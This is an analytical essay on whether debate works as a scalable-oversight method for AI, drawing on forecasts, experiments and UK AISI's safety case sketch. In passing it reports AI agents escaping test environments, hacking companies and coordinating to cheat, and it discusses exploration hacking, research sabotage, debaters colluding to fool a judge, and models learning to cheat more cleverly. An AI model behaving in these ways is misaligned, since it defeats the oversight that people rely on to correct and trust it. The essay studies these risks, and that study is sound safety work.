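In 2025 Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, conceded in an online discussion that debate didn't work yet. He thought model capability was a key bottleneck and possibly the only one. He also thought it more likely than not that his team would show decent results in some language-model domain, perhaps a toy one, by the end of that year. He compared debate to reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which he thought also hadn't worked until models became capable enough, in about 2024.

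RLHF has a similar history, having failed on language in 2017 before later becoming standard. But both methods eventually succeeded, and a method that will never work also looks premature for a while.

Shah's forecast came true about eight months late, judging by publication dates. Arnesen and colleagues had already trained debaters in 2024, before Shah made the forecast, and no known paper from 2025 reports that training by debate beat an ordinary grader. Kenton and colleagues published such a result in August 2026, but they may have had it earlier, since their models date from 2025. A miss of this size is weak evidence about Shah's underlying view, because someone who gives a 60% chance should expect to be wrong 40% of the time.

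The DeepMind experiment counts against the stronger claim that capability was the only bottleneck. Accuracy collapsed when critiques could be any length but not when they were limited to 150 words or fewer, even though the models were equally capable in both cases. Shah himself had expected debate to need "lots of fiddly design decisions" before it showed any benefit.

He said this in reply to a researcher who doubted that safety teams needed to work on debate. The researcher argued that if debate made the average reward more accurate, the many people trying to make models more useful would notice and adopt it. By that argument, debate's absence from training is a sign that it doesn't work well. Shah weakly bet against this, because training several agents together is expensive and most first attempts would fail for reasons unrelated to the idea. DeepMind's early runs fit his account, since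 a product team that had tried debate for a month and seen accuracy collapse would have had good reason to give up.

If the capability view is right, debate's advantage should grow as models improve, but the evidence so far is mixed. In Elasky and colleagues' grading experiments, debate helped the three most capable pairs of models and not the other two. But when they gave one of the successful pairs a stronger judge, most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared. Better models make better debaters but also better judges, which need less help. Someone could test the view by repeating DeepMind's experiment with newer models, harder problems and a judge that is just as far behind the proposer as before. If debate still gained only 2 points over a single grader, weak models would no longer be a good explanation for its small advantage.

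### Has anyone spent enough on it?

Julian Michael also thought debate had come too early, but he put more weight on resources. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a late 2024 talk, he said that models weren't very good at judging or debating, so training would probably need many people and a lot of feedback. He expected debate to become competitive only with "the kind of investment that the RLHF pipelines have".

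A large developer could afford to pay people to judge debates. If a person needs 20 minutes to judge a debate and is paid $30 an hour, each verdict costs $10, and 100,000 verdicts cost $1 million. But it is hard to know in advance whether the money would be well spent. Michael called debate "tricky to derisk", since a small experiment can fail just because it is small.

Nobody has published a test at anything like that scale. The New York University team collected 154 debates between people, and Kenton and colleagues trained without any human verdicts. The largest new source of money is Resolution's $160 million grant, only part of which is for debate. According to its job advertisement in the Astral Codex Ten newsletter's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had nearly 30 staff and wanted someone to raise roughly ten times as much funding and build stronger partnerships with frontier companies.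 It will need those partnerships if what is missing is access to a developer's own training pipeline.

The investment argument can be used to excuse any failure, since somebody could always have spent more. To be testable, it has to yield a prediction at a smaller scale. If human feedback is what debate lacks, a judge trained on 10,000 human verdicts should produce a better proposer than one trained on 1,000. If it did not, there would be little reason to expect 100,000 verdicts to help.

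### Did developers need it?

A developer has no reason to accept the drawbacks of a better reward while its current one is good enough. Shah made this point about MONA, another DeepMind safety method, which rewards an agent for steps that an overseer approves, so that the agent doesn't learn cheats that take many steps to work. He thought a developer could use MONA in production almost immediately. But it has drawbacks, and he saw no reason to accept them while RLHF, its variants and verifiable rewards made models behave well enough. Debate also takes more resources than ordinary grading, so the same reasoning applies to it.

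Before the summer of 2026, some safety researchers went much further. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Jan Leike was confident because he thought Anthropic could improve its safeguards "incrementally with our models". These views support postponing debate until ordinary graders can't judge a model's work.

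*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* explains why that model may not have arrived. Overseeing a system less intelligent than people shouldn't be very hard, because a person can read the transcript and see whether the system misbehaved. Oversight becomes hard when nobody can get the right answer by reading the transcript. On this account, the good behaviour of current models is poor evidence that developers can do without debate later, because the problem debate addresses has barely come up.

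Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recount that year's incidents in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of the same name. In May, agents began to break loose inside OpenAI and reached the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, and groups of agents were coordinating to cheat on their tasks and acquire resources. The three writers have argued for years that AI is likely to kill everyone, so they have reason to choose the most alarming details, but OpenAI has acknowledged the attack on Hugging Face.

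These incidents weakened the claim that ordinary training makes models behave well enough, but they did much less to create a need for debate. Investigators who looked at what the agents had done could recognise it as hacking without a second model to argue the point. The immediate needs were more secure test environments, closer monitoring and rewards that don't favour cheating. Anthropic responded to the models that guessed passwords by withdrawing the faulty environments, and no developer is known to have announced debate training in response to the summer's events.

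A developer might also need a better reward without realising it. Shah gave the example of a coding agent that learns to leave out error-checking because its programs then run faster. The programs fail more often in use, but the developer blames the difficulty of anticipating everything and fixes the failures one at a time. It would discover that the reward had caused them only if it trained a second agent another way and compared the two. Without such a comparison, a developer can sincerely but wrongly report that its graders are good enough. Shah's example concerned MONA, but a critic in a debate could also object to the missing checks.

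The case for waiting also depends on how much time there is. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but in his November interview with Patel he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down. If he is right about both, a developer that puts off work on debate until its graders fail may have only months to do it. In his Hinton Lectures the same month, Christiano called the existing fixes "promising but partial". According to the introduction to the lectures, models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. That is a reason to want something beyond better graders, but the same concern applies to debate, because a critic is another way of penalising cheating.

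If developers haven't used debate because they don't yet need it, we should expect them to start using it, or at least testing it at scale, once their graders fail on tasks they care about. If a developer reported that better tests, rubrics and stronger judges had all failed on some fuzzy task, and still did not try debate, that would count against this explanation. Too little time has passed since the summer to provide such a case.

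### What does the safety case still lack?

UK AISI's 2025 safety case sketch describes a hypothetical company that uses a model for its own AI research. One copy of the model gives advice but can't run code. Another works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The work excludes questions of value, and the model is not "extremely superhuman".

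To show that this is safe, the developer has to defend four claims:

- training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play
- with such play, the answers are wrong only in a small fraction of cases
- the fraction stays small in use, because debate training continues throughout
- errors at that rate can't add up to serious harm

The last claim depends partly on arithmetic. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, that makes 20 bad actions on average. The developer has a wide margin if sabotaging a research project undetected takes 200 bad actions, but the argument fails if it takes five. UK AISI treats each error as if a competent saboteur had chosen it, because nobody can tell in advance where the reward will be mistaken. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so ordinary mistakes also count toward the error rate. DeepMind's debate-trained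 model still got about a quarter of its mathematics problems wrong, which is far above the kind of error rate the argument needs.

Each of the four claims rests on something that researchers hadn't established in 2025. The table gives the main assumptions and the evidence since.

| Assumption | Status in the 2025 sketch | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| The debaters haven't avoided strategies that would have earned a high reward | No known way to guarantee it | DeepMind checked when the players stopped improving, which wouldn't reveal a strategy that both avoided |
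| Obfuscated arguments don't win | Relied on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished | The proof is now public but covers only stable arguments |
| Human verdicts, and the model that imitates them, have little consistent bias | Expected to be among the hardest parts | People with a false belief about a topic chose the right statement 44% of the time after a debate, up from 20% |
| A few bad actions can't do serious harm | Plausible if the data centre is secure | OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments |

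The first assumption concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying something during training so that training can't reinforce it. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Its reward would level off as if it had learned to play well, so the developer would see nothing wrong. UK AISI suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration could find, or looking inside the network for signs of avoidance. It calls the lack of a guarantee a major gap.

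Obfuscated arguments have had the most theoretical work, but researchers have learned little from experiments about how often they occur. Geoffrey Irving has written that most experiments on scalable oversight since the original work were too weak to detect the problem. A good result from such an experiment therefore doesn't show that trained debaters would avoid obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate also lacks the cross-examination that Barnes and Christiano introduced to catch debaters who shift the meaning of a word, and as of 2025 nobody had combined the two protocols.

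The sketch also has a deeper limit. Since nobody can check the answers directly, the developer would try to prove that debate gives the same result as having people judge every possible argument and counterargument. UK AISI assumes that this procedure would usually find the truth, but it may not, because some true answers rest on intuition that nobody can set out as an argument.

The low-stakes assumption has fared worst. In 2025 it was reasonable to imagine that a company could run an agent for 12 hours in a sealed data centre. OpenAI has since used test environments that it intended to contain its agents, and they failed, though they weren't the facility in the sketch. If an agent can get out, a single action may do serious harm, so a low average error rate is no longer enough. UK AISI has only early ideas for such high-stakes settings.

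*Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on the threat in the sketch. Judges were given AI safety research that someone had subtly sabotaged, along with genuine versions. Debate gave little or no benefit over a judge working alone. A method that used many agents, each investigating one possible kind of sabotage, did better. In 100 pairs of one sabotaged and one genuine project, it would rank the sabotaged project as more suspicious in about nine more pairs than a lone judge would, although the difference was within the noise. The work is unfinished and measures how well debate helps a judge detect sabotage, not what training by debate would do. The result is still discouraging, because research is the sort of fuzzy task UK AISI wanted debate for.

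Even a complete version of the safety case would leave out much of alignment. Michael criticised the idea that once a model is truthful, people can solve the rest of alignment by asking it what to do. Suppose a manager tells an agent to cut the hospital's waiting list, and it does so by removing patients who haven't called recently. A debate can settle whether the list is shorter, but whether the agent did what the manager wanted depends on something the manager never said and an outside judge doesn't know. The manager may not know either, or may change their mind after thinking about it. Michael wanted separate research on helping people work out what they want without manipulating them. UK AISI avoids the problem by excluding questions of value, and lists the step from honest answers to aligned behaviour as an open problem.

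Calling debate incomplete implies that researchers could supply the missing parts. UK AISI said it wasn't confident that they could. The assumption about stable arguments is probably the easiest to test, since researchers could take a few hundred real questions from AI research and count how many have a stable argument. If few did, prover-estimator debate would be of little use.

### Will debaters become persuasive faster than truthful?

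A more basic objection is that debate training rewards persuasion, which may improve faster than truthfulness. Even Arcadia Alignment, which works on debate, worries about this. According to Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), AI systems now persuade people better than specialists do.

A canvasser has no opponent, however, so part of this evidence bears more on consultancy than on debate. In a simple model of the difference, the judge's confidence in the honest side is 1 / (1 + e^−x), where x is the weight of the evidence for that side plus the honest speaker's persuasive skill minus the other speaker's. If the evidence is worth 1 and the speakers are equally skilled, the judge is 73% confident in the honest side. That doesn't change if training adds 3 to the skill of both speakers. But if a lone consultant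 argues for the false answer, the judge's confidence in that answer rises from 27% when the consultant has no persuasive skill to 88% when it has a skill of 3. An opponent of equal skill therefore makes the judge much harder to mislead.

The objection still holds if skilled persuasion makes the judge pay less attention to the evidence. Suppose two very skilful debaters confuse the judge so much that the evidence counts for 0.2 instead of 1. The judge's confidence in the honest side falls to 55%, even though the debaters are equally skilled. Their skills may also fail to cancel out because one role has an advantage, such as the last word.

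Michael answers that the opposing debater should point out manipulation. This works only if the judge can tell a fair complaint from a false one, and the debaters can try to persuade the judge about that too.

Experiments partly support both sides. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, but in the MATS runs the judge got much worse as the critic trained. DeepMind's judge stayed reliable for longer with a critic than without one. However, the researchers limited the length of the critiques, and the critic soon stopped clearly improving, so these runs don't show how a much more persuasive critic would have affected the same judge.

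Researchers could test this objection by holding the judge fixed and training increasingly capable debaters against it, on questions where the judge can't easily redo their work. The objection would be much weaker if the judge's accuracy held steady or rose while the debaters kept getting better at persuading other judges. If accuracy rose at first and then fell, debate would have the same problem as any other imperfect reward, though the problem would appear later.

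### How large a gap can oversight cross?

The persuasion objection gets stronger as the supervisor falls further behind. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by treating oversight as a contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They used a scale like chess ratings to estimate how the overseer's chance of success depends on the gap in general ability, then calculated how well a chain of overseers would do if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, the chain succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in three other games, which involved social deception, backdoors hidden in code and simulated wars. The rates fell further with larger gaps.

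A success rate of about half is much too low for a safety case. But debate did far better than the other games, and the experiment pitted a liar against a weaker opponent that had to expose it, an imbalance that the 2018 proposal is meant to avoid by using equally matched debaters. The figures are therefore a better guide to what happens when the only model a developer trusts is a weaker one. They also come from curves fitted to models that are now old, and those for the largest gaps are extrapolations.

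Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that equal debaters would solve the problem. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argued that sufficiently intelligent systems can probably act as a single system, even when people think they have set them against each other. If the debaters can predict each other well enough, each may gain more by sparing the other than by exposing it, and the judge would see a convincing but staged dispute. UK AISI's sketch, which Irving helped write, also warns that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating, because each can work out what the other will do.

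In their August 2026 debate, transcribed by gustaf, Yudkowsky and Irving first disagreed about whether current human institutions could align a superintelligence, then turned to scalable oversight. Part of their disagreement is about how much AI safety via debate has to achieve. Yudkowsky is concerned with systems far beyond human ability, where a single undetected failure could be fatal. The safety case that Irving co-wrote is for a system that is not extremely superhuman and whose mistakes people can tolerate. He and his co-authors hoped such a system could do the research needed to align its successors. Debate could work for that system and still fail on a superintelligence. Whether that would be good enough depends on whether the first system's alignment research can be trusted, and Yudelson and colleagues' early result is a reason for doubt.

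Yudkowsky's position is hard to test with current models, because he wouldn't be surprised if debate worked on systems that aren't yet clever enough to defeat it. Researchers could start by testing for collusion. They could train two debaters to share a goal that fooling the judge would advance, give them every opportunity to cooperate, and see whether the reward for winning still made them expose each other. If they kept doing so as they became more capable than the judge, that would be evidence against his position. If debaters not much more capable than today's models learned not to expose each other, a second debater would give a developer little protection from the first.
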